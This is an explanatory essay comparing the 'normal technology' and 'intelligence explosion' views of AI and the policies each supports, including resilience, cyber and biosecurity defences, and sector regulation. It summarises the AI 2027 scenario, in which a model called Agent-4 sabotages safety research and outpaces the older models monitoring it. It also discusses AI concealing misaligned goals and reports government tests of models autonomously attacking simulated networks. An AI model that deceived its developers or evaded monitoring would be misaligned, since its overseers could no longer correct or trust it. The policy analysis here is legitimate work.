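# Policy under two views of AI: normal technology and intelligence explosion

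## Two accounts of how AI changes the world

Governments try to shape how people and companies build and use artificial intelligence (AI) through laws, standards, public spending and international agreements. Since 2025, much of the debate over these policies has been about how fast AI will change society. On the normal technology view, AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, the speed of adoption limits its effects, and people can keep it under control. On the intelligence-explosion view, AI that automates AI research may improve itself so fast that it far exceeds human ability within months or a few years. The two views support different policies, and some measures that would help if one view is right would do harm if the other is.

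Two texts of April 2025, which appeared about two weeks apart by coincidence, set out these views. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, then a doctoral candidate there. They offer it as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat the technology. The essay compares AI to electricity, the car and the internet, so "normal" does not mean minor, as the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) points out in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, which they consider incoherent as usually stated.

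The other text, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a forecast written as a dated story. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 until its systems surpass humans at everything. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander, a blogger, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean for their organisation, the AI Futures Project. They drew on trend extrapolation, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that vague claims are more likely to come true, but detailed ones give people specific hypotheses to examine, even if a particular one is unlikely.

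The story has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". The podcast page for 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarizes the outcomes as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Neither ending is a proposal, and the introduction to AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* describes the text as "not a recommendation or exhortation". The group's policy proposals are mainly in later work, especially *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), which proposes a slowdown that the United States and China would verify.

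### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new method to a changed society into four stages and find limits on the speed of each. Invention, the development of new methods such as large language models, depends on hardware, money and researchers' willingness to leave popular ideas. Innovation, the making of products from those methods, is slowed by errors too serious to learn from freely and by know-how that organisations have never written down. Adoption, the decision by a person, team or firm to use a product, takes time because people have to change their habits and learn what can go wrong. Diffusion, the wider social process by which use spreads and deepens, can require new laws, new norms and changes in how firms are organised, which no single user can bring about.

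Their main example is the electrification of factories, which they take from the economic historian Paul David. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power hardly showed in productivity statistics. Factory owners who electrified saw no substantial gain in efficiency until they redesigned the whole layout of the factory around the production line. They also had to change workplace organisation and process control. Workers now had more autonomy, so hiring and training had to change too. Industries could learn how to do all this only by experiment.

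Software reaches users much faster than dynamos did, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that deployment is different from diffusion. A company can offer a new capability to hundreds of millions of people at once, while diffusion depends on how many use it, for how long and for what. They hold that impacts would come slowly even if progress in AI methods sped up without limit. A disappointing model or a breakthrough is therefore not evidence for or against their view.

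The analogy is weak in one respect, because an AI system, unlike an electric motor, can perhaps help a factory owner redraw the floor plan. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its reply to the essay, AI Futures Project concedes that industrial uses face more barriers, especially where they require robots and rebuilt factories, but expects AI to provide intellectual and bureaucratic help in overcoming them. It adds that the boldest adopters, including the AI laboratories, will set the pace.

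### Research that speeds up research

The scenario in *AI 2027* depends on AI R&D automation, the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. When the improved systems are then used to build even better ones, and so on, the process is called recursive self-improvement.

In the story, OpenBrain trains its models mainly to help with AI research. Algorithmic progress means getting more ability out of the same compute, the hardware and operations used to train and run AI. In early 2026, Agent-1 lets the company make in one week the algorithmic progress that would otherwise take a week and a half. This speedup, 1.5 in Agent-1's case, is called the AI R&D progress multiplier. Agent-2 raises it to 3 in January 2027. In March, Agent-3 outperforms the best human programmers, and 200,000 copies of it work in parallel. The multiplier reaches 10 in June and about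 50 in September, when Agent-4 makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress in about a week.

Outsiders see little of this. OpenBrain reserves Agent-2 for use inside the company (internal deployment). Only the immediate team, the leadership and security staff, a few dozen American officials and a number of Chinese spies know the full extent of its abilities. Britain's AI testing institute has an agreement to see models before deployment, but OpenBrain counts only external release as deployment. In July OpenBrain releases a cheaper and weaker version of Agent-3 to the public. The public first hears of Agent-4 in October, when a whistleblower leaks a memo to the *New York Times* with evidence that the system is working against its developers.

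The pace of events in the story is based on a separate estimate by Kokotajlo and Lifland in *Takeoff Forecast* (2025). For each gap between milestones, they guessed how long human researchers alone would need with a fixed supply of compute. They then simulated how much sooner the later milestone would arrive as AI sped up the work.

| Milestone | Median date, if the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 | Time humans alone would need to reach the next milestone | Progress multiplier |
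|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 4 years (15% chance of none) | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 19 years | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 95 years | 250 |
| Superintelligence | April 2028 | – | 2,000 |

Humans alone would need 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one. With AI speeding up the research by a factor that rises from 25 towards 250 along the way, the median time falls to about four months.

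Kokotajlo and Lifland account for bottlenecks in their forecast. They suppose that a superhuman coder makes coding about 100 times faster, but they expect overall progress to go only five times faster, because researchers still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and choose what to try next. If 1 percent of the work cannot go any faster, the whole can speed up at most a hundredfold. Multipliers of 250 and 2,000 therefore depend on AI speeding up almost every part of research, or choosing experiments so well that far fewer are needed. The 80 percent range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100, and in December 2025 they added a note that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

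### The dispute over bottlenecks

In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander separates obstacles to AI progress, such as scarce compute, from obstacles to automation, such as regulations and the time it takes to build a factory. If both kinds of obstacle are strong, change takes decades, because each small improvement in AI automates only a little more of the economy, including the chip factories needed for further improvement. *AI 2027* argues that scarce compute slows progress less than this, because smarter researchers use compute more efficiently. Alexander says algorithms have supplied about half of AI scaling since 2020.

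Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the decisive limits lie outside the AI system, where better technical design cannot remove them. Much of the most valuable knowledge concerns people and organisations. To gain more of it, an AI system would need drug trials, policy experiments or supervised use in real workplaces, which societies will not let anyone scale up at will. They compare AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess within hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars. The cars also improved through repeated practice, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how much driving each round could add. On this account, laboratory work alone will not produce strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, including learning and acting autonomously, but faster and more cheaply.

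The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It attributes the two decades to the amount of data present systems need, and argues that future systems could need less than today's systems, or even less than humans. It also argues that the usual obstacles to diffusion hardly apply inside the laboratories, where regulation is light and the staff are expert users who can work with the newest model at once. The group accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's point that automation of research will increase gradually, with no single moment of take-off, but notes that a continuous increase can still be very fast. It expects the laboratories to use superintelligence, once it exists, to overcome the remaining obstacles, for instance by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape.

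The example of the teenager is a fair answer on driving but a poor one on clinical trials, because a study that follows patients for five years takes five years, however little data the analyst needs. But AI research takes place largely on computers, where laboratories can generate data in bulk, so the argument from external limits is weakest there. It is stronger against the last step, from an AI that is superb at AI research to one that is superior to humans at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo and Lifland are also least sure about that step. Their 80 percent range for the time humans alone would need to complete it runs from 2.4 years to a million years.

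Narayanan and Kapoor judged in 2025 that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, but they conceded that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves it.

### Timelines

When the AI 2027 group published its forecast, it considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but its members' medians were later. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI was 2028, and Lifland's and Larsen's were 2031. Later that year, they wrote a joint essay with Narayanan and Kapoor, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. By then, the medians had moved to 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Lifland and 2033 for Larsen. In December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Much of the change came from lower estimates of how much AI speeds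 up research before coding is fully automated. In the 80,000 Hours interview of July 2026, Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as his median for the full automation of AI R&D. That milestone comes before strong AGI, so the date does not by itself show that his 2030 median for strong AGI had changed.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformative effects over decades, and in the joint essay they expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They give no probabilities and decline to write scenarios for 2035 or 2045, which they think makes sense only within the other worldview. They do accept one test, which their view would fail if someone developed and deployed strong AGI within the decade. On the intelligence-explosion view, a government that waited for the result would have little time left to act.

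### Four questions that link forecast to policy

Each side's policy program follows less directly from predicted dates, which give a legislature little to act on, than from beliefs about where harm arises, how much warning there will be, who will hold the capability, and whether defences can keep pace.

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's benefits and risks arise mainly in deployment, when a hospital, bank or criminal uses it. Policy based on their view would naturally focus on users, products and sector regulators. In *AI 2027*, the most serious events involve models the public has never used. Chinese agents steal Agent-2 from OpenBrain's servers, and Agent-4 sabotages safety research inside the company. A rule that takes effect on public release would cover neither event, so policy based on the intelligence-explosion view would focus on internal deployment.

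The two views differ just as much over whether there will be warning. In the normal technology view, organisations give AI consequential tasks only after it has proved itself on lesser ones, so dangerous failures show up early and at small scale, and regulators can learn from them. Kokotajlo fears that failures will stay hidden, because a capable system might understand that its goals differ from its developers' and conceal this until it no longer needs to. There is also little time to react in the story, where the superhuman AI researcher arrives five months after the superhuman coder and the government sets up its oversight committee only after the leak. Anyone who finds this plausible will want powers and inspectors in place beforehand.

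The two accounts differ on how widely AI capability is held. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that the knowledge needed to build strong models is already widespread and that costs keep falling. Restrictions would then mostly reduce competition and leave many users dependent on the same few models. In *AI 2027*, one company has a fifth of the world's AI compute and its rivals are some months behind, so a government can find and control the few places that matter. But the AI Futures Project also fears a monopoly on advanced AI, and its later program would let other companies and countries catch up.

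Whether defences can keep pace depends on the offence-defence balance, which is whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more in a given domain. Narayanan and Kapoor think that defenders with good AI can often find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them. They therefore favour building resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm, adapt and recover, before the harm occurs. In *AI 2027*, defenders outside the laboratory lack the newest systems, and the older models that monitor Agent-4 inside the laboratory can no longer follow what it does. Someone who expects this will want to slow the research itself. Even so, Kokotajlo thinks misuse by weak actors is mostly manageable, except for bioweapons.

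People who agree on the forecast still disagree about policy. According to the joint essay, OpenAI and Anthropic explicitly plan to automate their own research as fast as possible. Larsen told Axios (*New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, 2026) that he wants the same development to take perhaps a decade instead of a single year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, also emphasizes recursive self-improvement, but its *Thoughts on AI 2027* treats the race ending as the only realistic one and describes the slowdown ending as full of "wildly optimistic miracles". The companies, Larsen and MIRI disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe and whether rivals would keep an agreement.

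Narayanan and Kapoor also hold the political principle that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who thought an intelligence explosion quite possible could still oppose a licensing law for AI developers on that principle.

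## Resilience: defences outside the AI model

Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect the two camps to agree about AI risk, and they think estimates of its probability are too poorly grounded for a cost-benefit analysis. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they therefore look for policies that people with very different values can accept, and that still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them are false. They think resilience comes closest to meeting these criteria.

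### Four ways to govern a new technology

Narayanan and Kapoor take their framework from *Resilience*, by Marchant and Stevens (2017), two legal scholars at Arizona State University. *Resilience* sorts approaches to new technology by whether they act before or after harm occurs and whether they mainly permit the technology or restrain it.

| Approach | Type | How it works | Main weakness | Example |
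|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | Before harm, permissive | Regulators estimate the risks from scientific data and reduce them to an acceptable level | Data on new technologies are scarce | A new chemical |
| Precaution | Before harm, restrictive | Regulators hold the technology back until someone shows that it is safe | People lose the benefits while they wait | Genetic modification of a flu virus |
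| Liability | After harm, restrictive | Whoever causes harm pays for it | Victims often cannot prove who or what injured them | An accident with a self-driving car |
| Resilience | After harm, permissive | Society lets the technology go ahead, watches for harm, limits it and recovers | Some harm is irreversible | Artificial intelligence |

Risk analysis can be very unreliable. Marchant and Stevens cite estimates of the danger from dioxins and related chemicals that differed by a factor of 1,600 because analysts using the same experiments made different assumptions. Liability has the advantage of dealing with harm that has already happened, but a person with lung damage from carbon nanotubes would have to find out which of many manufacturers made the ones she inhaled, and by then that company might no longer exist.

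Resilience has two parts, limiting damage and recovering quickly. In Marchant and Stevens's example of a storm hitting an electricity network, the first is how few households lose power and the second is how quickly the company reconnects them. Most of the work comes after the damage but requires preparation beforehand. Some tools are procedures, such as monitoring a product after release or writing an expiry date into a law. Others are physical or technical, such as stockpiles, back-up systems and switches that turn off a dangerous product.

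Narayanan and Kapoor agree that risk analysis and precaution suit AI badly, because the risks are so hard to know before people use a system. They think liability would work better, but the cause of a harm is often uncertain and the threat of lawsuits can discourage development. They also extend the idea of resilience slightly, so that it includes making harm less likely after a shock as well as limiting the damage when harm occurs. Their examples of a shock include the theft of a company's model and the release of a powerful open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run and modify it.

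The framework does not settle the dispute between the two views, however. Marchant and Stevens chose resilience for AI in 2017 because they considered the danger from superintelligence "diffuse and distant". They chose precaution for the flu virus because its escape could cause an irreversible catastrophe, and they say the case for precaution is much stronger wherever the likely risks are serious and irreversible. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion can accept all of this and conclude that AI research also calls for precaution.

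### What resilience includes

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the many proposals for resilience into four groups:

- Protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets. Advances in AI may weaken them, but so may other shocks.
- Building the knowledge and institutions that later defences will need. This includes research on AI risks, transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems, technical experts in government, international cooperation and public understanding of AI.
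- Preparing for particular harms, with early warning systems, defences against known risks, incentives for defenders to adopt AI, compulsory reporting of adverse events, and legal protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers.
- Spreading AI, and authority over it, more widely. Governments would promote competition, including through open-weight releases, make AI available to defenders everywhere and divide regulation among several bodies.

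They concede that the last group of measures, which would spread AI widely, would help if AI is normal technology but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend that governments pursue these measures cautiously and be ready to change course. They call everything else on the list "no regret" policy, meaning that it helps whatever happens with AI.

Some of these measures are easier to reverse than others. A government can end a subsidy or merge two regulators, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it. A government that learns it was wrong about superintelligence can restrict only later releases.

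Some people who take an intelligence explosion more seriously also support the claim of "no regret". Fist, Khan and colleagues wrote *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026) for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They find empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but are less sure how much this automation would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. They recommend resilience partly because a society that can withstand more disruption can let AI advance further before it has to consider a slowdown.

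### Why the defences go downstream

AI companies try to prevent misuse mainly by training their models to refuse harmful requests. Narayanan and Kapoor think this cannot be the main defence, because whether a request is harmful depends on facts the model does not have.

Narayanan and Kapoor's example is phishing, in which a fraudster uses deceptive emails to get into a company's systems. The fraudster may use AI to collect personal details from social media, choose employees to target, write each one a personal message and use the passwords they send back. Narayanan and Kapoor say that none of these tasks is malicious in itself. This is hard to accept for the use of stolen passwords, but it is true of the writing. A marketing department might ask for exactly the same persuasive email, so a model strict enough to refuse the fraudster would also refuse the marketing department. The email becomes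 part of a crime because of how the fraudster combines the steps, and that information is in the fraudster's own software.

A developer could give the model more context, such as the user's personal data, so that it could better judge the user's intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this would breach the principle of least privilege, a basic rule of computer security that each part of a system should have only the access it needs. The data would also become a new target for theft.

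Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defences where attacks arrive. For phishing, these are email filters, browsers that block malicious websites, operating systems that prevent unauthorised access, and staff training. Security engineers developed these defences over decades to stop human fraudsters, and most work whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor still value training models to refuse, because it makes misuse harder for casual offenders.

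The phishing example is a stronger argument against relying on refusals than against relying on a developer's other safeguards. A company that runs a model on its own servers can review all of a customer's requests together and close the account if they form a suspicious pattern. A determined attacker can get around this by dividing the work among several providers or using an open-weight model. Monitoring by developers is therefore a useful addition to downstream defences, but it can't replace them.

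### Attackers need not wait for diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor are best known for arguing that AI will change the economy slowly, but they acknowledge in their reply to Derek Thompson (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) that this slowness does not protect against misuse. A criminal can use a new model on the day it becomes available, without the organisational changes that slow adoption in a hospital. The case for resilience to misuse therefore depends on the offence-defence balance and on how well societies prepare.

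Slow diffusion may even favour attackers. Most defenders are organisations, and if organisations change as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, attackers will often have a head start. Narayanan and Kapoor propose giving defenders incentives to adopt AI, which might shorten that head start but is unlikely to remove it.

Thompson agrees with them about the labour market, where he finds average growth, low unemployment and rising wages even for radiologists, but he disagrees about safety. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute reply, he argues that every general-purpose technology brings risks that are hard to foresee from earlier ones, and that AI is especially abnormal because it can develop abilities that even its developers didn't expect. He concludes that governments may be justified in taking extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from selling products that are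 too dangerous.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that resilience improves a society's ability to respond to harm wherever and whenever it arises, so it does not require anyone to predict what the next model will do. This is a good answer when a new ability leads to a familiar kind of attack, because an email filter or a reliable back-up helps even against a model that nobody foresaw. It is weaker in the case Thompson has in mind, where the ability opens up a kind of attack that has no defence yet. It is hard to say in general how often that will happen, so the argument has to be made separately for each domain.

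### Cybersecurity: the record and the new evidence

Cybersecurity is Kapoor and Narayanan's best example of resilience. The spread of the internet made new kinds of attack possible. Worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, caused billions of dollars in damage. Software companies responded by building safer browsers and operating systems, testing their code automatically, repairing flaws faster and offering bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report a flaw. Governments did not restrict access to computers in response.

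Some of the tools that found these flaws were superhuman in a narrow sense. A fuzzer, for example, feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs and records which ones make it fail. For years, fuzzers have found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone can download them, including criminals, but defenders benefited more. They can examine their own systems more deeply than outsiders can, and they paid for much of the tools' development. Google has since added language models to the fuzzers it uses on open-source software.

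Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful. For a time, teenagers could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. Kapoor and Narayanan think government action might plausibly have reduced the harm. They expect the transition to AI to be rough as well, and are most concerned about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. They want to protect these with AI-assisted red-teaming, in which friendly testers attack a system to find its weak points, and with bug bounties that cover more than technology companies' products. They consider the companies' own programmes for defenders, such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing, important but insufficient.

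The most systematic public evidence on how AI could help attackers comes from the British government's AI Security Institute. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) describes two kinds of test of a new Anthropic model. One used self-contained puzzles, in which the model had to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025, and Mythos Preview solved them 73 percent of the time.

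The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to complete takeover. The institute estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

A month later, the AI Security Institute tested a newer version of the same model and published the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). This version took over the corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also completed a second simulation, focused on industrial systems, that no model had solved before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over the corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts.

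The institute also estimates how fast these abilities grow. It rates each puzzle by the time a human expert needs, and calculates the length of task that a model can complete with 80 percent reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The institute does not know whether they are exceptions or the start of a faster trend. Only six of its puzzles take an expert eight hours or more, and both models solved nearly all of them, so the test could no longer measure the upper limit of their abilities. The institute also capped the amount of text each model could process per task, so the results understate what the models can do with a higher cap.

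These results are impressive, but the targets were weakly defended. Nobody was defending the simulated networks, they had little of the defensive software that companies often use, and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. It also began with access to the network. The AI Security Institute therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access, and says it can't be sure about well-defended ones. It advises organisations to install updates, control access, configure systems securely and keep logs. This fits Kapoor and Narayanan's position, since ordinary defences may still determine whether an attack succeeds. But many of the schools and hospitals they worry about lack those defences.

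There is less evidence on the defenders' side. The AI Security Institute's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute's engineers used leading models to look for faulty settings in their own research platform. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument relies on this kind of use, where defenders can give models access that an outside attacker would not have.

Sceptics have a different reason for calm. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports their point that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity tests, yet its launch led to no catastrophe. This is some evidence that a model with high test scores does not immediately lead to damage. However, GPT-5.5 runs on servers that its developer controls, where the developer can watch for misuse and exclude users. Its launch is therefore weaker evidence about what would happen if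 anyone could run an equally capable model without safeguards.

### How much time defenders have

How long defenders have to prepare depends partly on how soon open-weight models catch up with closed ones. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares two recent open-weight models with older closed ones. The better of the two, GLM-5.2, performed about as well on cybersecurity puzzles as the best closed models from four months earlier, and as well on simulated networks as a model almost seven months older. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

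Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind, they would match it between August and November that year. The institute warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat so large a jump. Fist and colleagues, who assume a lag of about eight months, expected Chinese organisations to be able to deploy such a model widely by the end of 2026. They calculated that the United States had around four months to prepare.

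Their own proposals would take much longer. One is "Operation Patchlight", a three-year national effort that would give the defenders of critical infrastructure AI security tools and free computing power to find and repair flaws in open-source software. Another would use AI to translate old code into Rust, a programming language that rules out whole classes of errors, with the most important libraries done before 2030. Both projects could be useful before they are finished and would help against later models, but neither could close most of the gaps within four months. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run. Judging by the figures, a program of resilience may need that help.

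Security also depends on spending. In the Mythos tests, the model did better the more computing the testers paid for. Drew Breunig concludes, as reported in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026), that if this continues, defenders will have to spend more on finding a system's flaws than attackers will spend on exploiting them.

At current prices, even a small hospital can afford many AI searches for weaknesses in its systems. According to the AI Security Institute, a full-length attempt to attack one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. A hospital is more likely to lack people who can repair the weaknesses without shutting down equipment that patients need. Where many organisations use the same software, one repair protects everyone who installs the update. Public money would probably do most good in repairing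 shared software and helping small organisations install updates promptly.

### Biosecurity

Kapoor and Narayanan make the same argument about biological weapons. AI may make information easier to obtain, but an attacker also needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill that is hard to learn from a text. Governments can therefore defend against attacks without controlling AI development. They can require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders, track access to dangerous materials, and ask trusted experts to look for gaps in the system. AI can help screen orders and assess the risk of new compounds. Since terrorists could already find information online, Kapoor and Narayanan say that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, and that the same defences work in either case.

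Fist and colleagues support most of these measures but think that biology favours the attacker. They argue that attackers mainly lack information and practical knowledge, which AI can increasingly supply, while defenders are mainly held back by physical limits, such as the capacity to manufacture vaccines and equipment. AI would therefore speed up attack more than defence.

If they are right, the history of computer worms is a poor guide. A company can send a software repair to millions of machines within days, but a vaccine has to be developed, tested in trials and produced. So Fist and colleagues want much of the physical capacity in place before an outbreak. They propose an early warning system, costing $80 million a year, to look for new pathogens in wastewater and in samples from travellers. They would also stockpile respirators, keep factories ready to produce medicines and run large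 trials of technologies that clean indoor air. Alongside these downstream defences, they want the government to test new models for biological risks and develop standards for safeguards.

Researchers still disagree about how much AI helps a would-be attacker. Fist and colleagues report that its measured effect on novices was not significant as of mid-2025, though models have since improved on every biology benchmark. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, claims that leading models already give meaningful help. It calls biosecurity the most concrete catastrophic risk, because a disaster would not require AI to act on its own. But it concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusions about resilience could hold despite its objections.

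Most of these measures would also help against a natural pandemic, so the case for them does not depend on whether biology favours the attacker. That question does affect whether they are enough. An attacker can evade screening by finding one supplier that does not take part. If biology does favour the attacker, the case for also restricting what models can do is stronger here than in cybersecurity.

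### Downstream defences against superintelligence

So far the attacker has been a person using AI as a tool. The AI Futures Project expects that within two to ten years, recursive self-improvement will produce AI so capable that Narayanan and Kapoor's judgments about what AI can't do will no longer matter. On this view, a network that keeps out human criminals offers little protection against an AI system that understands the network far better than its designers do.

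Narayanan and Kapoor reject the premise, but they also argue that the same downstream defences protect against misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of its developer or user. Hardened infrastructure is more difficult for anyone to attack, including an AI system. Developers can inspect a model's internals, and better AI improves the detection of deception as well as deception itself. Existing controls on important decisions, such as financial checks and safety rules, add further protection.

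"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help to establish whether it is. It compares this risk to that of the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave YR4 a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty.

Several layers of defence are much safer than one if they fail for different reasons. For example, a burglar who can pick locks may still wake the dog. But if an AI system gets past one safeguard because it plans better than the people who designed the safeguard, it may get past the others for the same reason. Extra layers would then help less than Narayanan and Kapoor suppose.

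Downstream defences also do little about events inside a laboratory, such as those in *AI 2027*. Some measures on Narayanan and Kapoor's list would still help there. Legal protection could encourage whistleblowers like the one in the story, and better cybersecurity could have made Agent-2 harder to steal. These measures might expose or delay a problem, but someone would still have to stop the system. Resilience is therefore worth having on the intelligence-explosion view but cannot be the main defence.

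### Weak state capacity

Even if resilience is the right strategy, it may be hard to carry out. A president can impose some restrictions on a few AI companies by executive action, but resilience needs laws and money from Congress, cooperation among agencies, early warning systems, and a way to get information quickly to thousands of schools, utilities and local governments. In their reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that the American government is good at any of this. They blame decades in which procedures multiplied and more people gained the power to block decisions.

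Kapoor and Narayanan call the government's record on resilience underwhelming. As of May 2026, they had seen no concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency, audits and legal protection for safety research. Members of Congress had sent a letter urging better coordination on cyber risks, but it contained only recommendations. Kapoor and Narayanan understand why restrictions look more attractive, since the burden falls on the companies that create the risk and the executive branch can act alone.

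Getting many institutions to act together seems to be a bigger obstacle than cost, and money alone does not solve it. Besides the $80 million a year for detecting pathogens, Fist and colleagues ask for at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models. These are small sums for a national government.

This admission weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that restricting AI would require an unrealistic degree of coordination, because their own program also requires a good deal of it. Their answer is that the two policies fail differently. If half the hospitals in a country secure their networks, those hospitals are safer, whatever the other half do. A policy of keeping a dangerous model out of circulation can fail completely after one leak, or after one discovery that makes such models cheap to train. Narayanan and Kapoor expect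 such a failure to do more damage if governments have relied on restriction and neglected everything else.

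## Sectoral regulation and policies that speed adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience as the defense against attacks and sudden shocks. For accidents and other harm from ordinary use, they rely mainly on the regulators that already oversee sectors such as medicine, finance and transport. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they approve of how regulators focus more on AI's use than on its development, with exceptions such as transparency rules for developers. They also want governments to help useful AI spread, because they think its benefits will not arrive automatically.

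### Why regulate use

An example in "AI as Normal Technology" shows why a developer's own tests are not enough. Epic, a medical software company, made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In testing, the tool was therefore partly relying on diagnoses that doctors had already made, which do not exist yet when a warning would be useful.

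A regulator that knows hospitals can ask how a tool performs on a real ward, whether the tool is a large language model or a simple formula. Narayanan and Kapoor note that most high-risk sectors already have rules that apply with or without AI. The US Food and Drug Administration, for instance, supervises medical devices. Regulators can also add rules when a new danger appears. In the Flash Crash of 2010, share prices fell suddenly, and automated trading probably played a part. Regulators then introduced circuit breakers that halt trading.

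The developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee every context in which customers will use it, so Narayanan and Kapoor think a law that makes the developer responsible for the risks in each one would be impossible to comply with.

### How regulation ends a race to cut safety

Competition can push companies to use AI carelessly. Suppose two companies deliver parcels by robot, and one saves money by testing its robots less. If injured pedestrians pay their own hospital bills, that company can charge less and take customers from its rival until the rival cuts its testing too. Customers cannot easily tell which robots are safe, so they do not reward the company that tests more. But if the law makes each company pay for the injuries it causes, or an inspector can take away its permit, cutting tests no longer saves money.

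Narayanan and Kapoor say that races in which companies neglect safety to compete were extremely common in the past, in American steamboats, mines, meatpacking, garment factories and early aviation. They say these races end once regulation makes companies bear the cost of poor safety. Regulators can control how companies work through standards and inspections, make them liable for the results, or give buyers better information through labels and certificates.

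Self-driving cars are Narayanan and Kapoor's main example from AI. Waymo reportedly had a strong safety culture, put its cars on the road cautiously and published information voluntarily. It also had the best safety record. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse safety outcomes and lost its licence. By April 2025, when the essay appeared, it was about to shut down. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for lax safety. Tesla, which critics often accused of using customers as test drivers, faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, but Narayanan and Kapoor could not yet say how much its attitude to safety would harm the company.

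Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety caused much of the difference in commercial success. Four companies are too few to establish this, since they also differed in technology and money. Cruise is the most convincing case, because losing its licence was a large part of why it fell behind Waymo, but a regulator made that decision. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the role of regulation in the industry as small but helpful, but their own account of Cruise suggests it was larger.

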